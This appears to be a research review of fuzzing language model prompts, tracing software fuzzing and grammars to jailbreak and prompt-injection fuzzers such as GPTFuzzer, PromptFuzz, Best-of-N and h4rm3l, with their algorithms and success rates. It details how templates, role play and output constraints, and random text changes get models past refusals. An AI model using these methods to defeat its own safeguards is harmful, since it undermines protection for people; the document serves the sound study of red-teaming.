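# Grammar-aware fuzzing of language model prompts and the effect of context length on safety behaviour

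## Fuzzing, grammars, prompts and context windows

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs and checking each result for signs of failure. Software engineers have used it since about 1990 to find crashes and security holes in operating systems, browsers and compilers. Since 2023 researchers have also applied it to language models, where the input is a prompt and the failure they look for is unsafe behaviour, such as answering a request that the model should decline. Some of these fuzzers are grammar-aware, meaning that they change a prompt's structural parts instead of individual characters.

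A related line of research measures how safety behaviour changes as the input grows, and what happens when it fills the model's context window. Together, the two lines examine which changes in a prompt's form and length affect whether a model behaves safely. Form and length are hard to separate in practice, because almost any rewrite changes the length slightly and a long input has a structure of its own.

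### Random input and a simple oracle

Fuzzing is named after fuzz, a program that generates random characters. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) wrote it after one of them logged on to a Unix workstation from home during a storm and noise on the phone line added stray characters to what he typed, crashing ordinary system programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in December 1990, they report feeding fuzz's output to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs. On each of the six versions of Unix that they tested at length, between 24 and 33 per cent of the programs crashed or hung.

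An oracle decides whether a test result counts as a failure. Under the UW-Madison group's simple oracle, a program failed if it crashed or looped forever and passed otherwise, with no check that its output made sense. On the project's web page, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the group says that this criterion and the random input make classic fuzzing easy to automate and allow comparisons across operating systems.

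A crash oracle, however, catches only crashes. *SoK* (2024), a study of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, mentions finer oracles such as sanitizers and differential testing. Sanitizers are checks built into a program to report errors that would otherwise pass silently. Differential testing typically runs two implementations on the same input and flags any disagreement. In *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) define a fuzzer more generally as something that runs a program on inputs beyond what the program expects, and an oracle as what decides whether a run violates a stated policy. The policy can be anything, provided that an observer of the run can tell whether the program broke it.

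Miller and his colleagues also varied length, using streams of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bytes. One of the most common faults they found was a program that copied its input into a fixed-size array without checking for the end. The sorting utility tsort, for instance, read words of any length into arrays of 50 characters. A C string needs one position for its end marker, so each array could hold a word of at most 49 characters. A boundary test, which tries inputs just below, at and just above a limit, would locate this fault exactly with words of 48, 49 and 50 characters. Streams that grow tenfold at a time can show that a limit exists, but only roughly where. Even a well-placed boundary test can miss the fault if the oracle is weak, because a single character written past the end of an array may do no visible damage.

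Some very short inputs caused crashes. One version of the command shell csh crashed on a five-character string. The shell copied the string into an error message, then passed the message to a printing routine that treats a percent sign as the start of a formatting command. Because the program did not separate text from instructions, the routine treated part of the user's text as an instruction.

### Seeds, mutation and feedback

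Most later fuzzers start from a seed, an existing input from which the fuzzer makes variants. (The number that starts a random generator is also called a seed.) A mutation operator is a rule for changing an input. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a fuzzer that Michał Zalewski released in 2013, has operators that flip bits, add or subtract small numbers, delete or insert data and splice two files together. Another operator does a simple form of boundary testing, without information about the program's actual limits, by inserting numbers that are often limits, such as 0 or the largest value that a standard integer can hold.

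AFL's main contribution was feedback. Its compiler tools insert small probes at the branch points of a program, and the probes record each jump from one block of code to the next. The share of a program that a set of tests has exercised is its coverage, and AFL searches for inputs that extend it:

1. Put the seeds in a queue and take the next one.
2. Trim it to the smallest version that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
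3. Mutate it many times and run the program on every variant.
4. Add to the queue any variant that triggers a jump not seen before, and return to the queue.

Suppose one input sends the program through blocks A, B, C, D and E, and a second sends it through A, B, D, C and E. Both reach the same blocks, but the second makes new jumps, such as B to D, so AFL keeps it and mutates it further. AFL trims files partly for speed and partly because a random change to a large file is less likely to hit the few parts that control the format.

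AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of AFL hosted by its successor project, compares blind mutation with AFL's guided mutation. The target was GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to text files, and the only seed was a dummy text file. Blind mutation reached 182 blocks of code in one round, and 228 when it ran for about as many cycles as the guided versions. AFL reached 1,765. Its best input was an edit list in four parts, while blind mutation had produced the first four bytes of one. These are a developer's figures for one program, on a page marked as outdated, but AFL reached nearly eight times as many blocks, which leaves little doubt that guidance helped.

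Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much they observe of the program under test. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, a white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, and a grey-box fuzzer such as AFL uses partial information about the internals, such as coverage. Testing a commercial language model over the internet is normally black-box.

### Grammars and derivation trees

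Coverage feedback helps less when a program checks the form of its input before it does anything else. Compilers and database engines do this with a parser, which works out the structure of a text. In *Grammar-Aware Coverage-Guided Fuzzing with Grammarinator and AFL++* (2026), Hodován and Kiss observe that byte-level mutation of highly structured inputs mostly yields invalid ones, which the parser rejects early. The code that runs after the parser then gets very little testing.

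A grammar offers a way past the parser. It is a set of rewriting rules that defines which inputs are well formed and can also generate them. Here is a cut-down version of the arithmetic grammar in The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars*, part of an online textbook with runnable code:

```
<expr>  ::= <term> + <expr> | <term>
<term>  ::= ( <expr> ) | <digit>
<digit> ::= 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
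```

Names in angle brackets are symbols that still need expanding, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and the spaces are only for legibility. The grammar is context-free, meaning the left side of every rule is a single symbol, so a rule applies wherever its symbol occurs, regardless of the surrounding symbols. Because `<expr>` and `<term>` refer to each other, parentheses can nest to any depth.

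The example also shows how rarely random characters form a valid expression. The language uses 13 characters, which make 2,197 possible strings of three characters. Of these, 110 are valid expressions, or one in 20. The proportion falls to one in 283 at five characters and about one in 3,800 at seven. It would be even lower if the strings could include letters and punctuation marks that the language doesn't use.

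To generate an input, a fuzzer starts from `<expr>` and keeps replacing symbols until only final text remains. One possible run picks `<term> + <expr>` first, turns `<term>` into `<digit>` and then into 2, and takes `<expr>` through `<term>` and `<digit>` to another 2. A derivation tree records these choices:

```
<expr>
├── <term> ── <digit> ── 2
├── +
└── <expr> ── <term> ── <digit> ── 2
```

The leaves, from top to bottom, spell `2+2`. Unlike the string alone, the tree records which characters belong together. As The Fuzzing Book's *Efficient Grammar Fuzzing* points out, this makes it simple to exchange one part for another.

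A grammar-aware fuzzer can also mutate an existing input. It parses the input into a tree, changes the tree and writes it out again, which is the procedure in The Fuzzing Book's *Grammars for Mutation Testing*. It can regenerate a branch, for example by replacing the lower `<expr>` in the tree for `2+2` with `(7+1)` to get `2+(7+1)`. It can also take a branch from another tree, as long as the symbol at its top matches. A byte-level fuzzer that overwrites the plus sign in `2+2` with a parenthesis gets `2)2`, which the parser rejects. A grammar-aware fuzzer can also produce invalid inputs, but it can choose the fault, such as dropping the last parenthesis of `2+(7+1)` and leaving everything else intact. If the program then misbehaves, the tester knows which part of the structure to look at.

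According to The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing with Grammars*, LangFuzz, a fuzzer that parses existing JavaScript programs and recombines their fragments, has found more than 2,600 bugs in JavaScript interpreters. But using a grammar does not guarantee good results. Hodován and Kiss ran five fuzzers on a JavaScript engine for 48 hours, five times each. Their own combination of grammar-based mutation with AFL++ achieved the highest coverage and found the most distinct crashes. Plain AFL++, which mutates bytes, came second in coverage. Another grammar-based tool, which could not read the engine's existing test files and had to generate its own seeds, came last. Hodován and Kiss attribute its result to the missing seeds, which seems plausible, although they tested only one target and had not yet measured their own tool's components separately.

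Recursive rules also make length hard to control. Even with a cap on the number of unexpanded symbols, The Fuzzing Book's simplest generator produced many arithmetic expressions tens of thousands of characters long. Practical tools limit the size of the tree directly. Hodován and Kiss, for example, allowed a maximum depth of 25 and at most 500 leaves. Without such a limit, a tester who compares two structures may also be comparing two different lengths.

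Context-free rules are also limited in what they can express. If the arithmetic grammar included division, it would generate `1/0` as readily as `1/2`. *ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of database queries that follow the grammar of SQL but refer to tables in ways that make no sense. Context-free grammars with fixed rule probabilities also have difficulty with dependencies between distant parts. For example, a SQL query is more likely to have a clause that filters groups if it also has a clause that forms them, but such a grammar treats the two choices as independent.

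Grammar-aware fuzzing needs a grammar, but many input formats have no usable specification. Bastani, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars*, showed that a program can infer a grammar from a few seed inputs if it can test whether the target accepts an input. From the seed `<a>hi</a>`, their tool GLADE guesses that the inner text may repeat, tries `<a>hihi</a>`, and keeps the guess because the target accepts it. It discards a guess if the target rejects any of the trial strings. The resulting grammar only approximates the real format, because the trial strings are a sample of the infinitely many inputs that a guess would admit.

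In this report, a "grammar" describes the structure of an input, such as where its delimiters go, and has little to do with the rules of English. A prompt full of spelling mistakes can still be well formed if its delimiters are in place. Developers of language models also use the word for rules that constrain a model's output, for example so that it can produce only valid JSON. This report does not cover that use.

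### Prompts, tokens and the context window

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A common word may be a single token, while a rare name, a line of code or a sentence in a less common language may take many more tokens than its length suggests. Each model family splits text differently, so the same prompt can contain a different number of tokens for different models.

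What a user types is usually only part of what the model receives. Suppose a cookery service instructs its assistant to answer in French, and a user asks for a soup recipe. The service's instruction is the system message. Software joins it to the user's question using a chat template, a fixed format that combines the system message, user turns, role markers and delimiters into one input string. The markers show where each contribution begins and whose it is. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, and its ability to distinguish the service's instruction from the user's text depends on those markers and on what it has learned about them. The csh shell failed in a similar situation, where data and instructions shared one string.

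The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once, and the user's latest question may be a small part of that total. In a window of 8,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, a system message of 500 tokens, 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 1,500 tokens of search results or other tool output leave 1,000 for the new question and, on systems that count the answer towards the limit, for the answer too. A boundary test would use totals of 7,999, 8,000 and 8,001 tokens. Beyond the limit, the outcome depends on the surrounding software, which may return an error, drop part of the input (truncation) or replace the history with a summary (compaction). Unlike a fixed-size array, a model may also change its behaviour gradually long before the limit, so shorter lengths need testing too.

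Safety behaviour comes largely from training that happens after a model has first learned to predict text. In refusal training, developers use examples and ratings of answers to teach the model to decline requests that would help someone do serious harm and to answer the rest. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests but would be useless. Developers intend the model to decide based on what a request asks for, in its context. Writing a request in capital letters, putting it inside a JSON object or placing it after forty pages of meeting minutes does not make a harmless request harmful or a harmful one acceptable. But the training examples have particular wordings, layouts and lengths, and a model may learn to rely on those features as well as on the meaning.

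To look for such failures, a fuzzer needs replacements for two parts of the classical method, crash detection and code coverage. A harmful answer does not crash anything, so a person or a judge (a classifier or language model that serves as an automatic oracle) has to read the output and decide whether it is a failure. Code coverage gives little guidance because the software that runs a model executes much the same code for every prompt, so the fuzzer needs some other sign that one variant has come closer to a failure than the last.

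## How prompt mutation developed, 2023 to 2026

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) puts a trained judge in place of both missing parts. The fuzzer uses the judge's verdicts to identify failures and to choose which variants to build on. The rest of the design follows AFL. The same group presented a peer-reviewed version with new experiments, *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), at the USENIX Security conference.

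The group looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should decline. People were already sharing jailbreaks online as templates, passages that describe a scene or a role and leave a gap for the question. The group found one template that worked on an older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but failed after an update. When they added text at its start, it worked on both versions. This is a single example, but it suggests that the update taught the model to resist a particular text more than the request behind it.

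### How GPTFuzzer works

A harmless template might read "You are a patient cookery teacher. A new student asks: [QUESTION]". GPTFuzzer changes the text around the gap and never the question itself. Its loop has six steps:

1. Fill a pool with seed templates. The group used 77 that people had written.
2. Select one template from the pool.
3. Have a language model rewrite it.
4. Put a test question in the gap and send the prompt to the target model. Some runs do this with 100 questions for every template.
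5. Pass each answer to the judge.
6. Add the new template to the pool if it succeeded on at least one question, discard it if not, and return to step 2 until the queries run out.

Step 2 is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler with many machines has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that he has hardly tried. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives every template a score and selects the highest:

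```
score = r + c × sqrt( 2 ln N / (n + 1) )
```

Here r is the template's average reward, N the number of iterations so far, n the number of times the fuzzer has selected this template, and c a constant that sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose N is 100 and c is 0.5. A template with an average reward of 0.30 after 20 selections scores 0.63. Another with an average of 0.10 after two selections scores 0.98, so the fuzzer tries it next. If its average is still 0.10 after 20 selections, its score will have fallen to about 0.43, and the first template will again have the higher score.

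The group worried that UCB would settle on an early success and keep rewriting its descendants. Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search that arranges the templates in a tree, with each successful rewrite as a child of the template it came from. The search starts at the root and moves at each level to the child with the highest score, calculated with a formula much like the one above. At each level it can also stop, with probability p, rather than always continuing to a template with no children as an ordinary tree search would. This gives older templates further rewrites too.

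It also reduces the reward for long lines of descent. A successful template passes `max(reward − α × path length, β)` up the tree, and the published settings are α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and p = 0.1. A template that works on 90 of 100 questions earns 0.9, which becomes 0.6 on a path of three nodes. On a path of eight nodes it would become 0.1, so the minimum of 0.2 applies. This minimum has a side effect that the group does not discuss, which is that the rewards do little to distinguish between weaker templates. A template that works on one question in 100 gets 0.2, the same as one that works on 50 and sits on a path of three nodes.

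For step 3, the group wrote five mutation operators, each an instruction to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran the model with random sampling, so the same instruction gave a different result each time.

- Generate writes a new template in a similar style, for example one about a gardening guide instead of a cookery teacher.
- Crossover blends two templates into one.
- Expand adds text at the beginning. The group had first wanted to insert text anywhere, but the model often failed to follow that instruction.
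- Shorten condenses the template, which helps when a prompt is close to the target's input limit.
- Rephrase changes the wording and sentence structure and keeps the meaning.

The judge is RoBERTa, a small language model that the group trained on 7,700 answers they had labelled by hand. They counted an answer as a jailbreak if it contained the prohibited content, even with warnings attached, and as a refusal if it was written in the requested role but left out the content. On answers to questions not seen in training, RoBERTa matched the labels 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4 matched them 92 per cent of the time and took 87 minutes to judge 1,540 answers, compared with 37 seconds for RoBERTa. A search for stock refusal phrases matched the labels only 71 per cent of the time.

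AFL uses code coverage to measure partial progress, but GPTFuzzer has no equivalent when it works on a single question, because a template either succeeds or fails. If the fuzzer stops at the first success, every earlier reward is zero, so the search can only spread its attempts across the seeds unless it carries its pool over from earlier questions. The feedback becomes useful when the fuzzer tests each template on 100 questions, because the reward is then a fraction that can rise gradually.

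### What GPTFuzzer found

The main measure in this work is the attack success rate, which for a single template is the share of test questions on which the judge rates the resulting answer harmful. The 77 human-written templates were already very effective against two of the three models that Yu and colleagues tested first. The best one succeeded on 99 of 100 questions with both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-7B, an open model. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily for safety, was much more resistant: the best template succeeded on 20 questions, and none of the 77 worked on 46 of the questions.

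GPTFuzzer could then make up to 500 queries for each of those 46 questions. Starting from all 77 templates, it succeeded on 43 questions, with an average of 178 queries. Starting from only the five best templates, it succeeded on all 46, with an average of 22. Starting from only templates that had failed on every question, it succeeded on 21. The loop was the same in each case, so most of the difference came from the choice of seed templates.

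In a separate experiment, the fuzzer searched for templates that worked on many questions. With 50,000 queries, it could test about 500 templates on 100 questions each. The best template succeeded on 60 per cent of the questions, compared with 20 per cent for the best human-written one, and at least one of the top five succeeded on 87 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is somewhat too high, because the template was chosen using the same questions that guided the search, and the best of 500 will usually owe part of its score to luck. The group's transfer test avoided this problem by using 100 new questions. They fuzzed three models together, then tried the five best templates on the new questions and on other models. At least one of the five succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the questions with Claude 2 and more than 60 per cent with GPT-4.

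For the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues chose 100 questions on which none of the human-written templates worked for either target model. With a limit of 500 queries per question, the fuzzer succeeded on about 97 questions with a newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, using an average of 225 queries, and on 90 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using an average of 345. A successful template for GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about five cents. These results are averaged over five runs, which makes them more reliable than the 2023 figures.

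The 2024 experiments also show which parts of the design matter. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template reached 58 per cent with the complete tool, but only 34 per cent when the fuzzer picked seeds at random and 29 per cent when it took them in turn. Ordinary UCB reached 54 per cent and ordinary tree search 50 per cent. Using rewards to choose seeds therefore added roughly 15 to 25 points, and the changes in MCTS-Explore added another four to eight. Removing a single operator lowered the result by two to six points. The smaller of these losses may be due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs of the complete tool was three points.

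All these models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Later tools mostly kept the loop and replaced its parts.

### What later fuzzers changed

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to prompt injection, where text that a model is supposed to process contains instructions that override the developer's. For example, a document sent to a translation service might include a line asking for a poem about the sea, and the injection has worked if the service returns a poem. The test cases came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to protect an access code and other players try to get past them. Each defence puts text before and after the attacker's input.

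The game allows a much simpler oracle, which counts an attack as successful if the output contains the access code or, in the second task, the phrase "Access Granted". It needs no trained judge, but it would also count a refusal that quoted the phrase as a success.

PromptFuzz also deals with the problem of weak seeds, by spending part of its effort on finding out which ones are worth keeping. It works in two stages:

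1. In the preparation stage it applies all five operators to each of 80 seeds and tries the results on 50 practice defences, which takes about 20,000 queries for one full pass. It keeps the 50 best seeds, records how well each operator did and saves the most successful rewrites.
2. In the focus stage it attacks 150 different defences. It chooses more successful operators more often, and shows the rewriting model three saved examples that resemble the current seed.

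PromptFuzz also stops testing a variant once it can no longer reach half of the best success rate so far. If the best rate is 60 per cent across 150 defences, a new variant needs 45 successes. If its first 106 attempts fail, only 44 defences remain, so PromptFuzz drops it and saves the remaining queries.

With 150,000 queries per task, the best PromptFuzz prompt extracted the code from 65 per cent of the defences and produced the target phrase against 75 per cent. Yu and colleagues also tested an adapted GPTFuzzer, which reached 35 and 53 per cent. This is one of the better comparisons in the field, since both tools had the same targets, oracle and number of queries. PromptFuzz's advantage on the second task depended on two of its additions, the ranking of seeds and the early stop. Removing either one lowered its result to about 41 per cent, below the adapted GPTFuzzer.

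*Papillon* (2024) removed the human-written seeds. Its template pool starts empty, and a language model writes a fictional role or setting for each question. By default, every question gets ten such attempts. Any template that succeeds goes into the pool, and unsolved questions move to a second stage, where the fuzzer can also adapt the successful templates. Because the pool carries over between questions, later questions benefit from earlier successes, which they could not do if each question had a separate run. However, the result for a question can then depend on its place in the queue.

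*Papillon* adds a second judge. RoBERTa first flags harmful answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then scores them from 1 to 10 on whether they violate guidelines and address the question. An answer needs at least 8 to count as a success. The second judge is there to reject answers that are harmful but unrelated to the question, which RoBERTa can flag. With at most 100 queries per question, *Papillon* reports success on 80 per cent of its questions with GPT-4 and 58 per cent with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

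Gohil (2025) designed JBFuzz for speed. GPTFuzzer has to call a language model for every rewrite, whereas JBFuzz replaces words with synonyms, which takes almost no time. Its lightweight evaluator turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and classifies the embedding. Gohil reports an average success rate of 99 per cent across nine models, with about seven queries and 60 seconds per question. JBFuzz spends 94 per cent of that time waiting for the target to answer.

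Seven queries allow little searching, so much of the success probably comes from the seeds. Gohil wrote new seeds that keep the themes of earlier successful jailbreaks but use different wording and structure. He also states that the work does not assess how much the harmful answers would help someone do what the question asks.

TurboFuzzLLM, by Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), returned to GPTFuzzer's approach of searching for reusable templates and made it more efficient. They report attack success rates of at least 95 per cent on public question sets, including against GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

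### Why the success rates are not comparable

Going by the headline figures, JBFuzz needs seven queries where GPTFuzzer needed hundreds, and has a higher success rate as well. But the published results for GPTFuzzer alone, on the same model, range from 38 to 93 per cent:

| Results for GPTFuzzer on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Questions | Query limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (2023), each question separately, all seeds | 46 that resisted the human-written templates | 500 per question | 93% |
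| Same paper, best single template | 100 | 50,000 in total | 60% |
| Same paper, any of the best five templates | 100 | 50,000 in total | 87% |
| Yu and colleagues (2024), each question separately | 100 that resisted the human-written templates | 500 per question | 90% |
| Same paper, best single template | the same 100 | 50,000 in total | 58% |
| *Papillon*, its own run of GPTFuzzer | subset of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests | 100 per question | 38% |

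The 60 and 87 per cent figures come from the same experiment and differ only in whether one template or any of five had to work. The 38 per cent figure reflects a smaller budget, different questions and a stricter judge, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. A ranking of fuzzers based on one number from each paper would mostly reflect these differences in how the tests were set up and scored.

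Average query counts can also mislead because *Papillon* calculates them only over the questions on which an attack succeeded, so an attack that works only on the easiest questions looks efficient. In its comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older method called AutoDAN averages one query but succeeds on just 4 per cent of the questions, while Papillon averages 37 and succeeds on 58 per cent. On GPT-4, GPTFuzzer averages 20 queries and succeeds on 22 per cent of the questions, while Papillon averages 27 and succeeds on 80 per cent. Counting only queries to the target also leaves out other model calls. Most of these tools call a language model to write each variant, and some call another to judge the answers.

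A fair comparison would run every tool on the same questions and model version with the same judge, and plot the success rate against the number of queries. It would also include a baseline that uses the same number of queries to try random variants or repeat the request unchanged. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of a fuzzer's success comes from its search method rather than the number of attempts.

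### Random variation and repeated attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) tested how well repeated attempts work. The method makes small random changes to the text of a request, such as shuffling letters or switching between capitals and lower case. A question about onion soup might become "hOW do I mkae oNion SoUp?" The method sends up to N variants and counts the request as a success if any of them produces a harmful answer. It has no seed pool or selection rule and doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. With 10,000 variants per request, it succeeded on 89 per cent of requests with GPT-4o and 78 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

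The attack success rate here belongs to a number of attempts as much as to a model. Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)^N
```

If the probability p of a harmful answer is 0.01 on each attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 99 per cent after 500, which was GPTFuzzer's limit for a single question. If p is 0.0001, the chance is only 5 per cent after 500 attempts and reaches 63 per cent after about 10,000.

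In GPTFuzzer's first experiment, the human-written templates had failed on 46 questions. Each question had been tried with 77 prompts, with one answer per prompt, before the fuzzer was allowed up to 500 more attempts. Some of the fuzzer's 43 successes may simply have come from the larger number of tries. The 2024 comparison of selection methods is better evidence for guided search because every version had the same budget.

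Across a whole set of requests, Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate followed a curve of this form:

```
−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)
```

ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The right-hand side is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always divides −log(ASR) by the same factor. If b were 0.3, that factor would be about 2, and a success rate of 50 per cent would rise to 71 per cent with ten times as many attempts and 84 per cent with a hundred times as many. Testers can use such a curve to estimate the success rate of a large run from a smaller one.

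For a single request, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This falls exponentially with N, much faster than the fitted power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. The value of p varies widely between requests, and the few hardest requests account for most of the failures that remain after many attempts.

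The average success rate across a mixed set of requests rises slowly with repeated attempts, even though the curve for each request is exponential. In a test set where a quarter of the requests have a success probability of p = 0.1 per attempt, a quarter 0.01, a quarter 0.001 and a quarter 0.0001, one attempt at each gives an average success rate of 2.8 per cent. If every request had that same probability, 100 attempts would bring the rate to 94 per cent. In the mixed set it reaches only 43 per cent, because nearly all the requests in the first quarter have succeeded, but only about two-thirds of those in the second and few of the rest. The rate reaches 68 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 91 per cent after 10,000.

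A power law requires the share of requests with p below x to be proportional to x^b when x is small. After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded and most with p well below it have not, so the share still unsolved is roughly the share with p below 1/N, which is proportional to N^(−b).

The full calculation averages (1 − p)^N over all requests. Let the density of p near zero be C × p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), and the average becomes

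```
∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp  ≈  C Γ(b) N^(−b)
```

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. This is the failure rate. When failures are rare, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the failure rate, which gives the curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted, with a = C Γ(b). The exponent b therefore describes how many very hard requests the test set contains. A low b means that many requests have tiny success probabilities, so extra attempts bring slow progress.

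Two models can therefore have the same success rate after one attempt and very different rates after 10,000, and so can two sets of requests on one model. Schaeffer and colleagues show that estimating the spread of p directly gives better forecasts than fitting a curve to the average, and takes far fewer attempts.

These forecasts can be wrong because the fitted curve always approaches 100 per cent. If 10 per cent of the requests could never succeed, the true curve would level off at 90 per cent, but a run that stopped early might not show this. A request that has failed 1,000 times may have p = 0 or p = 0.0001, and the data would look much the same. The independence assumption can also fail. A provider may block an account after repeated violations, a risk that Yu and colleagues mention for GPTFuzzer, and a fuzzer with useful feedback should become more likely to succeed as it runs.

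### What these mutators leave alone

All these tools treat a prompt as a passage of text, apart from the gap for the question. GPTFuzzer's operators can change any sentence in a template, but they don't represent a prompt's parts or how they fit together. They can't deliberately move a question from the user's turn into a quoted document, swap two sections, or leave out one closing delimiter while keeping the rest intact. A rewriting model might do some of this by accident, but the fuzzer wouldn't record it. JBFuzz changes words, and Best-of-N changes characters. The Tensor Trust defences put instructions on both sides of the attacker's text, but PromptFuzz varies only the text in the middle.

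Yu and colleagues considered grammar-based mutation, but rejected the operators of Nautilus, a grammar-based fuzzer for software, along with AFL's random ones, arguing that such changes would make natural language ungrammatical or meaningless. The objection is convincing for random changes to bits and bytes. It is weaker for a grammar whose smallest units are whole sentences or messages, because a fuzzer can rearrange those without damaging the wording inside them.

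Ignoring structure also makes the results harder to interpret. If a template starts to work after Expand has added three sentences at the beginning, the cause could be what the sentences say, the greater length or the later position of the question. The tools do not need to separate these causes to find a variant that works. Length seems to matter in some cases. When *Papillon* limited its templates to 50 tokens instead of 200, its success rate with GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 90 to 60 per cent. With GPT-4, a limit of 100 tokens made little difference. Shorter templates also have room for less content, so this test does not isolate the effect of length.

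Other tools do give the fuzzer access to a prompt's parts. FuzzLLM and h4rm3l build prompts from components that they can recombine, and TemplateFuzz works on the chat template.

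## Describing the space of prompts with a grammar

Some researchers built their test prompts from separate parts so they could track what changed from one prompt to the next. An early tool of this kind, *FuzzLLM* by Yao and three co-authors, appeared in September 2023.

### Templates with slots

FuzzLLM divides a jailbreak into a template, a constraint and a question. The template fixes the structure for a class of attacks and has slots for the other two parts. The constraint is a phrase that carries the main feature of the class. With three cities and five questions, a harmless template such as "You run a bakery in [CITY]. A customer asks: [QUESTION]" yields 15 prompts with the same structure.

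Yao and colleagues sorted known jailbreaks into three classes. Role play sets up a fictional scene, an output constraint restricts the form of the answer, and privilege escalation directly tries to get the model to drop its restrictions. They combined classes by appending the constraint section of one template to another and keeping a single slot for the question. The three classes give seven combinations, including each class alone. They then used ChatGPT to rephrase the templates for variety.

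They tested eight models with 300 prompts from each of the seven combinations. These are the attack success rates for three of the models:

| Classes in the template | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | LongChat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 5% | 17% | 94% |
| Output constraint | 6% | 17% | 59% |
| Privilege escalation | 4% | 10% | 55% |
| Role play + output constraint | 38% | 50% | 81% |
| Role play + privilege escalation | 13% | 23% | 79% |
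| Privilege escalation + output constraint | 9% | 21% | 64% |
| All three | 18% | 26% | 77% |

On GPT-4, role play and output constraints did little separately but succeeded on 38 per cent of prompts together. Adding the third class lowered the rate to 18 per cent. On LongChat, role play alone did better than any combination. A tester who tried each class only separately would have missed the largest effect on GPT-4.

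The judge, an open model called Vicuna-13B, mislabelled about 4 per cent of the answers in a manual check. The rates for single classes on GPT-4 are hardly larger than that, so they may be mostly labelling error, but the 38 per cent rate can't be. Combined templates are also longer than their parts, but length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the longest templates, with all three classes, did worse than the best pair.

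Composing prompts was not clearly better than rewriting them. An earlier rewriting method, which the group reproduced, succeeded on 12 per cent of prompts with GPT-4, compared with 13 per cent for FuzzLLM overall and 20 per cent for its combined templates. On Vicuna, the rewriting method succeeded on 80 per cent of prompts and FuzzLLM on 75 per cent. FuzzLLM's advantage is that every result comes from a known combination of parts.

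### Programs that transform a prompt

*H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) replaced slots with a small programming language. Its primitives are functions that change a text, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding a passage before it. A program is a chain of primitives. Suppose one primitive puts a text in capitals and another adds "Answer briefly." at the start. In that order, they turn "How do I make onion soup?" into "Answer briefly. HOW DO I MAKE ONION SOUP?" In the opposite order, the added sentence is in capitals too.

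A program is independent of any particular request, so, like a GPTFuzzer template, it has an attack success rate across many requests. The group looked for programs with a high rate by program synthesis, meaning that software writes and tests candidate programs:

1. Start a pool with 22 known attacks, each expressed as a program.
2. Pick 15 programs from the pool as examples, favouring those with high success rates.
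3. Have a language model write 20 new programs from the examples and the list of primitives.
4. Run every valid program on five harmful requests and have the judge score the answers.
5. Add the programs that beat the pool's average, and return to step 2.

In step 2, the best version of the search gives each example a random weight drawn from a beta distribution. The mean is the example's success rate s, and the variance is s(1 − s)/(λt + 1), where t is the round number and λ is a constant. For s = 0.6, the standard deviation falls from 0.22 when λt is 4 to 0.05 when λt is 99. Weaker examples therefore have a fair chance of outweighing stronger ones in early rounds and a much smaller chance later.

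Across six models, the search produced 15,891 new programs, including 2,656 with an estimated success rate of at least 40 per cent, or two successes in five requests. A program with a true success rate of 10 per cent would succeed at least twice in five requests about one time in twelve, so some of the 2,656 probably qualified by luck. The group's benchmark is more reliable because it tried the ten best programs for each model on 50 requests. The highest rates were 94 per cent with GPT-4o, 90 with Llama-3-70B, 88 with GPT-3.5, 82 with Claude 3 Haiku, 74 with Llama-3-8B and 44 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic had noticed the harmful output and added filters to the group's account, so the two Claude figures are not comparable with the rest.

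The judge is a weak point. It agreed with the human consensus on 78 per cent of 122 answers, while individual annotators did so on 93 per cent. Doumbouya and colleagues call the judge's result strong alignment with human judgment, which seems generous.

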